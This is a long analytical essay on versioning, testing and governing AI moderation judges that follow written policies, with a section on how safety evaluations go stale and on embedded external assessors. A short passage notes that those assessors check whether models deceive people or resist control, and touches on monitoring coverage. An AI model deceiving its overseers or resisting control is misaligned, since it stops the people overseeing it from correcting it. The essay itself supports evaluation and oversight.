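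Moderation software already handles part of this. ROOST's *Zentropi CoPE* explains how to connect Zentropi's judge to Coop, ROOST's tool for moderators. Each policy version has its own ID, and an enforcement rule in Coop specifies that ID and a threshold, such as a score above 0.8, so a moderator can look up which text and threshold applied. Because the ID covers only the policy definition, a forum would still have to record which model was running, who approved the change and why. It would also have to record when the judge read only part of a post, since the system cuts off anything longer than 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 English words).

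### When only the text survives

A forum that saves only its policy text will struggle with old appeals. Suppose a member appeals in November against the removal of a post in June. The forum rechecks the post against the June policy, using its current AI model, and the post passes. The model may have made a mistake in June, the supplier may have updated it since then, or the forum may have raised its threshold for removal. The forum can't tell which from the policy text alone.

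The saved text may also differ from the instructions the judge received. For example, xAI's manually updated history of Grok's prompts lacked a line that Grok was following. The software that calls the judge should therefore automatically record the instructions it sends.

If the forum runs an open model, it can keep the model too. A model with 9 billion parameters takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the forum rents a model and the supplier retires it, nobody can rerun the old rule on that model. The forum can still show the stored verdict and score, and look up how the old version treated similar posts in the stored test set. It can also run the old text on a newer model, as long as it doesn't present the result as what the old model would have decided. The moderator can then decide the appeal without a model by reading the text that was in force.

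Because verdicts vary between reruns, the forum should run the judge on the post many times and report how often it removes the post. If the judge removes it in 19 of 20 runs, the original removal was typical of that version. If the judge removes it in 11 of 20, the original decision was close to a coin toss, which is a good reason for a person to decide. If the judge never removes it in 20 runs, the true removal rate is probably below 14%, so the forum should suspect that the record is wrong or incomplete.

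### Which edits need an explanation

Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to a prompt's structure, formatting and phrasing, with the reason for each. They base it on the version control used for code, and suggest also logging the judge's inputs, the parts of the policy included in the prompt, and the judge's outputs. These records would let a company or an outside reviewer see which changes in wording coincided with changes in verdicts, though they wouldn't reveal how the model interprets a prompt.

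Small changes in wording can shift enforcement, so a company that documents only major edits will lose track of how its rule has changed. But if staff have to document every edit, however small, they lose much of the time that policy-as-prompt saved.

Software can resolve part of the dilemma by automatically saving the text, time and editor's name for every edit. But people have limited time to explain and approve edits. To decide which edits need that time, the forum can classify each one by what the editor intended and by how many more verdicts it changes than a rerun under the unedited rules would.

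| | Few extra flips | Many extra flips |
|---|---|---|
| Author meant to leave the rule alone | Software logs the edit | Somebody reviews the flips before release |
| Author meant to change the rule | Somebody finds out why verdicts stayed the same | The full approval process applies |

Even correcting a typo can change many verdicts. Suppose a forum's rule prohibits selling cheats "accept for offline play", and an engineer corrects the word to "except". On 1,000 stored posts that mention cheats, the correction changes 90 verdicts, while rerunning the old text changes 8. A policy writer reads the 90 posts and finds that most are offers of offline cheats, which the AI judge had been removing despite the exemption. She can approve the correction the same day because it brings enforcement into line with the published rule. She would have stopped the release if the changed verdicts had been on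 warnings about dishonest sellers. The forum can also use the version number on each verdict to find members who were punished because of the typo and restore their posts.

The number of verdicts an edit flips would be a poor guide on its own to how much review the edit needs, because an edit on a rare subject flips few verdicts in an ordinary sample. A looser rule on death threats might affect one post in 50,000 and still deserve a long discussion. Authors could also avoid review by testing their edits on posts whose verdicts they know won't change, so someone else should choose the test posts. Flipped verdicts should be counted against the fixed baseline as well as the previous version.

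### The Judge Card

To record test results, a forum could borrow from the Judge Card, a one-page reporting form that Weng and colleagues designed for benchmarks that use AI judges. The card lists the model, its supplier, its snapshot or version, and the test date. It also identifies the policy and test items and lists settings such as the temperature and the rule for handling malformed answers. The card then gives the judge's rerun noise, its results on the three principles of policy invariance, and its Policy Invariance Score, with a label from "unreliable" (below 0.4) to "robust" (0.8 and above).

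The form should include the date and the policy because DeepSeek-V3.2's score varied with both. Its first score was 0.28, or "unreliable". When Weng and colleagues collected its verdicts again later under the same policy, it scored 0.48, and under a second policy it scored 0.66, or "moderate". Someone who saw only one of these cards could misjudge the model. A forum also can't reuse a card after changing models, because different judges mostly changed their verdicts on different records.

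The rule for handling unreadable answers can matter as much as the choice of model. In the records used for Gemini 3 Flash's main result, about a fifth of its answers to reworded policies were unreadable. Its score is 0.41 if those answers are excluded and 0.03 if each counts as a flip. A benchmark can report both scores, but a forum has to either leave the post up or take it down, and the version record should include which default it uses.

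The card has no field for an author, an approver or a reason, because Weng and colleagues wanted to document judges, not the decisions of the people using them. It also covers only English policies and two possible verdicts. The forum can attach a card to its version record as evidence, but it still has to record why it adopted version 13.

### Testing version 13

Before releasing version 13, the forum does a shadow run, in which the system judges live posts under both versions 12 and 13 but only version 12's verdicts take effect. It applies both versions to the same 10,000 posts during the same week, so that the effect of a system update can't be mistaken for an effect of the edit. The verdicts differ on 180 posts. Experts read those posts without knowing which version produced which verdict, and they agree with version 13 on 120 and with version 12 on 60.

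The other 9,820 posts don't affect the comparison, because on each one the two versions were either both right or both wrong. Version 13 therefore gets 60 more posts right, a net gain of 0.6 percentage points, and the experts read 180 posts instead of 10,000. Their review doesn't reveal mistakes that both versions make, so the forum still needs a golden set.

A gain this small might be luck. McNemar's test, a standard method for comparing two classifiers on the same items, starts from the assumption that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either version. It then measures how far the actual split departs from half and half:

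(120 − 60)² ÷ (120 + 60) = 3,600 ÷ 180 = 20

If the versions were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and reach 20 or more about once in 130,000 tries. The gain is almost certainly real, though its size is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9 points. The test assumes the posts are independent, so if 50 of them were copies of one advertisement, the forum should count them once.

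The forum also runs version 12 a second time, and 80 verdicts differ from the first run. If version 13 is about as noisy, about 80 of the 180 disagreements would have appeared without any edit. These should favour each version about equally, 40 each. That leaves roughly 100 disagreements caused by the edit, 80 for the better and 20 for the worse. The net gain is still 60 because the noise cancels out on average, and McNemar's test already accounts for it. But the forum can't attribute the changed verdict on any one of the 180 posts to the edit without rerunning that post.

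The average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 posts are in a regional dialect where "I'll sort you out" is an ordinary promise of help, and Version 13 tends to classify the phrase as a coded offer.

| Posts | Number | New verdict better | Old verdict better | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the dialect | 1,000 | 5 | 35 | −3.0 points |
| All others | 9,000 | 115 | 25 | +1.0 point |
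| Total | 10,000 | 120 | 60 | +0.6 points |

The forum would improve enforcement for most members while wrongly removing the posts of a few. The loss is too lopsided to be chance (McNemar's statistic for the dialect alone is 22.5), but nobody would see it without splitting the results by dialect. Palla and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in their playlist data. As they added facts and examples to the policy, average accuracy rose, but accuracy in individual categories varied between versions. Dialects deserve particular attention because some judges are less reliable outside standard English. ROOST warns that CoPE's performance drops significantly outside US English, and advises regular audits because biases in the training data may affect demographic groups differently.

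Small groups are harder to protect. If the sample held only 100 dialect posts and the old verdict was better on all four disagreements, a split that extreme would still arise by chance one time in eight. The forum would have to deliberately collect more dialect posts. It also needs experts who speak the dialect, or its panel may side with version 13 for the same reason the judge did.

### Staged release, rollback and expiry

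Suppose the forum adds a sentence about the dialect phrase, repeats the test and is satisfied with the result. A shadow run still can't show how members will react, because the new verdicts have no consequences. The forum could therefore apply the revised version to 1% of posts, then 10%, then all of them, and watch the appeals at each stage. With 100,000 posts a day and the same rate of disagreement, the first stage would change only about 18 verdicts a day. That is enough to catch a disaster but too few to reveal a 3-point loss for one dialect, so the forum has to check for that loss in the shadow run.

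During a staged release, two members can post the same thing and get different verdicts. That is tolerable for a few days if the edit only makes verdicts match the published rule, especially if moderators decide appeals under the more lenient version. A new prohibition should start for everybody on the announced date, though the forum can send warnings instead of removing posts for the first week.

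Rollback means returning to the previous version. The forum should decide beforehand what will trigger it, because people who have just released a change tend to find reasons to wait. One trigger could be moderators restoring twice as many posts on appeal as usual. Switching back takes seconds if the forum kept the complete configuration, but it doesn't undo the verdicts already given. If the new version ran on every post for 16 hours, the length of time xAI's faulty Grok update was live, it would judge about 67,000 posts and change about 1,200 verdicts. The forum can find those posts and judge them again only if it recorded the version number with each verdict.

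The version record for an emergency rule should include its expiry date. Restoring the whole previous version on that date could erase later edits to other rules, so the emergency rule should be a separate clause that the software can remove without changing the rest of the text. Since removing a clause is also an edit, the forum should test the text without it before the expiry date. Each renewal needs a new reason and the approver's name. A rule renewed three times is no longer an emergency measure and should go through the ordinary process.

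### Safety evaluations and later policy changes

AI companies face a version of the same problem when they publish safety evaluations. Their safeguards often include a judge that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones, so the results depend on the judge's policy text and threshold. Suppose that at launch the judge blocks 96 of 100 test requests for help with biological weapons. Three months later, biologists complain that it also blocks ordinary questions about viruses. The company loosens the policy, and the judge now blocks 88 of the 100. The change may be sensible, but the launch document will still show 96%.

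This is a realistic case because OpenAI often launches a model with stricter policies and adjusts them later. Outside tests don't necessarily help, because many happen before release. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early model versions before deployment since GPT-4. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing only the finished model isn't enough either. It observes that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself, for example, on whether the company's monitoring covers every place it uses the model.

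A simple remedy is to print the version number of the safeguard policy next to the test result, rerun the same test requests whenever the policy changes, and publish a correction if the result falls below a stated level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, already does something similar for documents. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, and specified that the review covered the February 11 version. It then reviewed a March 3 version, listed the differences between its two reviews in an appendix, and promised another update if the public version contained changes that affected its opinion. Readers can therefore tell which version each review covers. However, the dates identify versions of the report, and a company could change a safeguard without changing the report.

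Repeated assessments can also catch such changes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed companies instead of single models, and METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone releases a model. An assessor who returns every six months could notice that a judge has become more permissive, though possibly months after the change.

Some companies publish change logs for their high-level rules. OpenAI includes one in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks. It also publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, in a public repository where readers can compare them line by line. This is a better history than most platforms offer for their content rules. But the instructions that OpenAI's judge models read are separate documents, and comparing wording can't show how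 many verdicts changed. A useful log for a safeguard policy would also record, for each change, the share of a fixed set of test requests that get a different verdict under the new version.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

If companies won't publish the edits to their safeguard policies, outside evaluators working within the companies might still see them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The risk of helping malicious actors applies directly to a judge model's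 instructions.

Access of this kind is much better than reading what a company chooses to write. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under earlier terms when they assessed Anthropic's claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could not have discovered a policy change that the report left out.

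Evidence shown to an assessor may still not reach the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. If the same terms covered a review of safeguard policies, the public would learn what METR concluded and that some edits were secret, but perhaps not what those edits were.

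OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that four organisations would examine OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, monitoring systems and technical documentation, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Those materials could easily include a judge model's instructions. But the assessors' tasks, as described so far, mostly concern whether models deceive people or resist control, and METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. An assessor could complete such a task without reading the policies on which user requests to block.

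*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes how staff from Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks inside OpenAI from early December. They will see selected evaluations, many transcripts and the documents that support OpenAI's safety claims, though Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-level access. They can also request other material, which OpenAI may decline to provide, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. A request for the edit history of one safeguard policy would be informative whether OpenAI granted or declined it.

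The reasons for an edit may be harder to obtain than the edit itself, because people often explain a change only in a chat message. A researcher told NPR that none of the assessors at OpenAI can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research's staff also have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

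Embedded assessors' visits are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six staying for four months. A company can loosen a policy the week after the assessors leave, and the next team can find out only if the company kept a complete record between visits. Embedded assessors therefore make good version records more useful but can't replace them.

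### Privacy, secrecy and unread records

To rerun a verdict, a forum has to keep the post, so it will hold on to material that members wanted to delete, including private messages, accounts of self-harm and other people's addresses. One compromise is to delete the post once the time for appeals has passed but keep the version number, the score and a checksum, a short code computed from the post that changes if anybody alters a character. After that, the forum can rerun the verdict only if the member supplies a copy, which it can verify with the checksum. Tests for harm to particular groups can also lead a forum to keep sensitive information about its members. The forum should label posts by dialect instead of keeping a list of which members speak each one.

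Publishing the full instructions would help sellers evade the judge, so the public log might include only what changed for members, the date, the reason and the number of flipped verdicts, while an auditor sees everything. The forum can also publish a checksum of each secret version on the day it takes effect. An auditor who later receives the file can recompute the checksum to confirm that nobody has changed it since. The checksum doesn't show whether the judge was using that file, so the auditor has to rerun some stored verdicts to find out.

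Angry members may harass named authors, so the public log can give a job title while the internal record keeps the name. Staff at a forum that fears lawsuits may also stop writing candid reasons. If every entry reads "clarification", the reason field is useless and the flip counts are more trustworthy.

Records can also pile up unused. Moderators will use them if the appeals screen shows the old version of the rules next to the post. To check records that don't come up in appeals, the forum can choose 20 verdicts at random every three months. It can ask somebody outside the policy team to identify the version behind each verdict, rerun the judge and find the reason for the last edit. If one record in ten is broken, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one broken record.

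## The case that fast revision improves governance

Supporters of fast revision argue that a service that can change its rules in an afternoon can fix a mistake as soon as somebody finds it, try out a rule before adopting it, and respond to a new danger within hours. A small community can enforce its own rules instead of borrowing a large platform's. Because the rules are in words, people can also argue with them, which they can hardly do with a trained classifier. Supporters also think slow enforcement mostly kept bad rules in force, contrary to the argument from friction, which is that slowness made platforms discuss their rules.

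Some of the people who make the best case for fast revision also sell tools for it. Dave Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti studied AI judges at Stanford, then founded Zentropi to supply them to platforms (Bernard, 2025, *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation*). Anyone can download Zentropi's CoPE models, but connecting CoPE to the moderation tool Coop requires a Zentropi account, according to ROOST. OpenAI, which also sells access to AI models, gave the CoPE project in-kind support. These advocates know the problems of moderation well, but their evidence comes mostly from tests on stored posts. No live service appears to have published a before-and-after comparison showing that faster edits improved its moderation decisions.

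### Correcting known errors

When the forum learns that its judge is removing warnings about dishonest cheat sellers, it can correct the instructions the same day. Human reviewers take longer to adjust. In a 2024 Harvard talk published in *Transcript* (Iyer, 2024), Willner said that reviewers read the rules, use them a couple of times, and then work from an approximate memory until they get into trouble. Members of Airbnb's outsourced safety teams stayed about nine months on average, so the company was always training newcomers. Willner argued that a model's biases are easier to correct because they stay constant, while a workforce's biases change as people come and go. This advantage is smaller with a rented model, because the supplier can update it at any time.

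A quick correction helps only if the judge applies the new text well. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social network that employs most of the team. Expert moderators had sorted the posts into four levels by their risk of stirring up hostility between men and women. A policy change involving detailed exemptions then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts. A mid-sized open model given only the written policy had an average precision of 50% across the four levels before the change and 46% after it. A model trained on labelled posts remained well ahead, though its precision fell further, from 77% to 65%.

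Lu and colleagues advocate another method, which stores the policy as a library of past cases. A new post gets the most common label among similar cases, and moderators change the policy by relabelling cases. Average precision after the change was 83%. But the library held 40,000 cases, so if a fifth of them needed new labels, someone had to decide about 8,000 labels, which is much of the work that policy-as-prompt was meant to remove. A stronger judge with a plainer rule would probably have done better than 46%, and the researchers had a rival method to promote. Still, their result shows that a platform can keep making the same mistakes after correcting its policy text, even if the correction takes only a minute.

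### Testing a rule before adopting it

Willner called much of policy drafting "basically astrology" because writers had to guess how reviewers would react to their wording, and retraining reviewers took too long to allow experiments. Bernard reports that in 2025 Willner compared it to "designing airplanes without a wind tunnel". With an AI model as the judge, a policy team can test several drafts on the same posts and read the verdicts that differ.

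*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested AI models on four versions of the social network Bluesky's policy, from bare definitions of each category to a full text with principles, detailed rules and exceptions. On 1,000 random posts, the detailed rules roughly halved the number of posts that models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. Bluesky would have needed four separately trained groups of reviewers to run the same test with people. One open model, at about 50 posts a minute, could label the posts under all four versions in under an hour and a half.

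The same test could have helped Bluesky avoid a poor judge. Llama Guard, a specialised safety model, had an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, while the general model its developers built it from had 0.44. Llama Guard still scored lower when given the full policy.

Even with testing, though, the forum's members have to decide what they want from moderation. With the full policy, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored an F1 of 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's own moderation system. The researchers had judged 27 of the 1,000 posts to be violations. Gemini caught about 18 of them and flagged about 15 innocent posts, while Bluesky's system caught about three and flagged no innocent ones. Members who worry most about wrongful removals could reasonably prefer Bluesky's system despite its lower score.

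A test also needs someone to decide which verdicts are right. In this study, two of the researchers labelled each post, and a third settled their disagreements. If a forum's experts share a mistaken idea of what the rule should prohibit, testing will help them enforce that idea more accurately. Willner himself expects better enforcement to cause more fighting about values, because the choice of rule matters more once a platform can enforce it.

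### Finding ambiguity with two wordings

Testing can reveal an unclear rule before any member's post is removed under it. One method is binocular labelling, in which Chakrabarti and colleagues, the CoPE team, compared verdicts under two wordings of the same policy. They told Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, to write the second wording by changing the language as much as it could while keeping the meaning, format and length. They corrected odd word choices, then used SafetyKit, a labelling tool built on GPT-4, to apply both versions. When a post's two labels differed, a person decided which was more faithful to the policy.

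Suppose the forum does this with 1,000 posts. Each wording of the cheat rule flags 100 posts, and 90 posts are flagged by both. The F1 is 2 × 90 ÷ (100 + 100), or 0.9, about the level at which the CoPE team stopped revising. The verdicts differ on only 20 posts, so the policy writers read those instead of all 1,000. The original bans offering cheats "for sale", while the paraphrase bans offering them "in return for payment". One of the 20 posts offers a cheat in exchange for a rare sword in the game. The policy writers had never thought about barter, and now they can decide whether to ban it.

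The two verdicts may differ because the rule is unclear, because the judge's verdicts vary even on identical input, or because the judge reacts to rewording that doesn't change the meaning. To tell a weak judge from an unclear rule, two people can decide the disputed post separately. If they agree, the judge is probably at fault; otherwise, the rule needs work.

Matching verdicts can also mislead, because a model may treat barter as allowed by default under both wordings. Checking with a second model would expose some of these assumptions. Chakrabarti and colleagues used the method to prepare training data and don't report how many ambiguities it missed, so the method's value to a live service is plausible but unmeasured.

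### Rules for small communities

Large platforms mostly apply the same standards worldwide. Willner attributes this to the difficulty of running separate standards for each country. If adding a standard takes only another document, regions and small groups can have their own. Chakrabarti and colleagues hope this will turn users into "participatory citizens of their online communities", though they say they can't predict whether it will lead to more diversity in practice.

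Reddit, where volunteers run more than 100,000 communities, has begun a large trial of Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether posts fit the intent of a community's own rules (Android Authority, *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*, 2026). Moderators can test a rule on older posts before switching it on, and read logs of what the system did. According to Reddit, as quoted by Social Media Today, they also choose whether the system removes a post or sends it to a person.

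By August 2026, moderators from more than 700 communities had tested Rules Hub, and Reddit had made it available to new communities. The company said it wasn't ready to replace existing systems in larger or more complicated communities. TNW (2026) reports that Reddit also promised not to change existing enforcement until it had proved the replacements with moderators. The trial shows that communities will try such a tool, but these reports give no accuracy figures to show whether it enforces their rules well.

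The best evidence against the idea also comes from Reddit. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 comments that moderators in 1,989 communities had publicly marked as breaking a rule, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. A model had to pick the broken rule from the community's list or answer "No rules broken", so giving that answer every time would score 50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, scored only 58%. It did worst on rules that depend on what a particular community is for, scoring 44% on relevance and 43% on low-effort comments, compared with 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion.

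The scoring is stricter than most forums need. In one case, a member of the Santa Monica community told another, "You must work for Dell." The community has a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others. This counted as an error, even though the comment would have been removed under either rule. The researchers also matched comments from before March 2023 with rules from November 2025, so some moderators may have applied a different version.

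Training may help models enforce written rules. Samory and Pamfile (2026), in *Asking for It*, trained lightweight models to pick the broken rule from a community's full list, and found that the models worked well on communities and rules absent from the training data. For now, a community could let an AI judge enforce its civility rule and leave decisions about relevance to people.

### Ready-made policies and uniform rules

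Many small communities have nobody to write a detailed policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offered developers six policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard and similar models. They cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. Developers can copy, edit and translate them. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that advised on the policies, said they help set "a meaningful safety floor". OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't reflect the full extent of its internal policies. It published no test results with the announcement.

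ROOST hosts these policies in a shared library, along with one on terrorist content from the Christchurch Call Foundation. A service that would otherwise have had no policy for teenagers can now adopt one the same day.

But copying could make communities more alike. A fantasy role-playing forum that adopts the policy on violent role-play might remove the battles its members come for. The forum could edit the text, but if it copied the policy because it lacks policy staff, it probably has nobody to adapt it either. If a thousand forums use the same text and the same judge, they will share the same mistakes as well as the same protections. If the original author later fixes a mistake in the text, it will remain in each copy until somebody updates that copy.

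Communities' rules already covered similar subjects before these templates appeared. Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026), in *Federating Governance*, studied 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers on Mastodon, a social network whose independently run servers set their own rules. Rules on problems such as harassment, hate speech and illegal content dominated on servers of every size. Templates can therefore do little to make rules' subjects more uniform. The greater risk is that they will standardize definitions and exceptions, such as what a fantasy forum counts as violence.

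The effect of templates also depends on what communities would use otherwise. If the alternative is a trained classifier with fixed categories, a template leaves them more freedom, because they can at least edit its wording. To measure uniformity, researchers could run many forums' policies on the same posts and check whether the verdicts become more alike after forums adopt a template.

### Criticising a written rule

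Members have little basis for disputing a trained classifier's decision, which Willner described as a score meaning that a post is "shaped the same way" as earlier violations. A member who reads a written ban on "offering or promoting" cheats, by contrast, can object that "promoting" might cover a review, and can propose a better word. She can also ask why a policy protects some groups from insults but not others.

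This advantage shrinks if the text suits the model better than it suits human readers. Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, advised writers to define each important term, repeat it in bold, and list what each category excludes and includes. They conceded that such documents could be hard to maintain and so repetitive that people would struggle to read them. They also found that models tended to put an item in the first category that fitted, so moving an important category up the page would bias the model towards it. A member reading the policy might think the order was only layout. The advice dates from the time of GPT-4 and may matter less with newer models.

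A member can also spend time criticising a rule that has no effect. When the Bluesky researchers asked models to quote the rules behind their verdicts on 1,000 moderated posts, the open model Gemma 4 cited only half of the policy's 177 rules. Some of the uncited rules may not have applied to any of the posts, and the quoted rules may not have caused the verdicts. But the forum can investigate whether a written rule has an effect by deleting it and rerunning the posts, which it can't do with a classifier because a classifier has no written rules to delete.

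### Responding to new harms

The case for fast revision is strongest when a harm is new and spreading. Suppose a dangerous challenge appears on a video app with ten posts on the first day, and the daily number doubles every two days. Training a classifier usually takes thousands of examples. About two weeks would pass before 3,000 posts existed, and by then users would be adding nearly 1,300 a day. With an AI model that enforces written rules, moderators could describe the challenge after seeing the first few posts and start removing posts that afternoon.

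Many of the early posts, however, may be warnings from parents and teachers. Bernard reports that Kristina Gligoric, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, found that language models typically fail to distinguish counterspeech from the speech it opposes in at least 15–20% of cases. A rushed ban could remove posts that protect people. Telling models to reason step by step reduced these errors substantially, so the app should give its model that instruction and include some warnings in its first test. It will also need to explain any new slang, since judges handled unfamiliar terms badly in Alloula and colleagues' tests.

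### When speed pays

A simple calculation can help a platform decide whether to release an edit at once or review it first. Suppose an edit has a 90% chance of preventing 2,000 wrong verdicts a day and a 10% chance of causing 30,000 a day. A review would take 20 days and catch every bad edit. On average, waiting for it forgoes

0.9 × 2,000 × 20 = 36,000 corrections

Releasing the edit at once avoids that loss, but each day that a bad edit goes unnoticed adds an expected

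0.1 × 30,000 = 3,000 errors

Dividing 36,000 by 3,000 gives 12, so immediate release is better only if the platform would notice and reverse a bad edit in under 12 days. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different limits.

| Change to the example | Immediate release wins if the platform reverses a bad edit within |
|---|---|
| None | 12 days |
| The review takes 2 days | 1.2 days |
| The review catches only half of bad edits | 24 days |
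| The chance of a bad edit is 25% | 4 days |
| A bad edit causes 100,000 errors a day | 3.6 days |
| A good edit prevents 10,000 errors a day | 60 days |

Fast revision is easily better than a 20-day review, but it is better than a two-day review only if the platform notices a bad edit almost at once. The 25% figure is plausible, because three of the 12 prompts that improved on validation questions in Mitra and Mahmud's experiment got worse on new ones.

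If an edit causes thirty thousand errors a day on a platform that judges ten million posts a day, ordinary daily variation could hide them, because they are only 0.3% of verdicts. Wrongful removals produce appeals, but if the edit leaves harmful posts up instead, the platform depends on other users to report them.

A staged release can do better than either option. Suppose the platform applies the edit to 10% of posts for two days, which is long enough to detect a bad edit. This forgoes an expected 0.9 × 2,000 × 0.9 × 2 = 3,240 corrections and adds an expected 0.1 × 30,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 600 errors, for a total expected loss of 3,840. Releasing the edit to everyone and reversing a bad one after two days would add an expected 6,000 errors.

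All these figures weight every error equally, but some errors do irreversible harm. Restoring a shop owner's suspended account, for example, doesn't bring back the customers she lost in the meantime. Suppose one in every 1,000 errors from a bad edit is a suspension that does as much harm as 500 ordinary errors. The daily harm rises from 30,000 to about 45,000, and the limit falls from 12 days to eight. If the errors that a good edit prevents are just as serious, the limit returns to 12 days. Irreversible harm can therefore also be a reason to revise quickly, such as when teenagers are copying a dangerous challenge.

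The totals also don't show who bears the errors. A good edit might spare 2,000 people across the platform one mistake each, while a bad one might repeatedly silence speakers of a single dialect. The platform could give more weight to errors that fall on the same people, but somebody would have to choose the weight and defend it to those people.

The calculation doesn't account for legitimacy. A 20-day review that finds no mistake counts as 20 days of lost corrections, even if members had no other chance to object to the rule.
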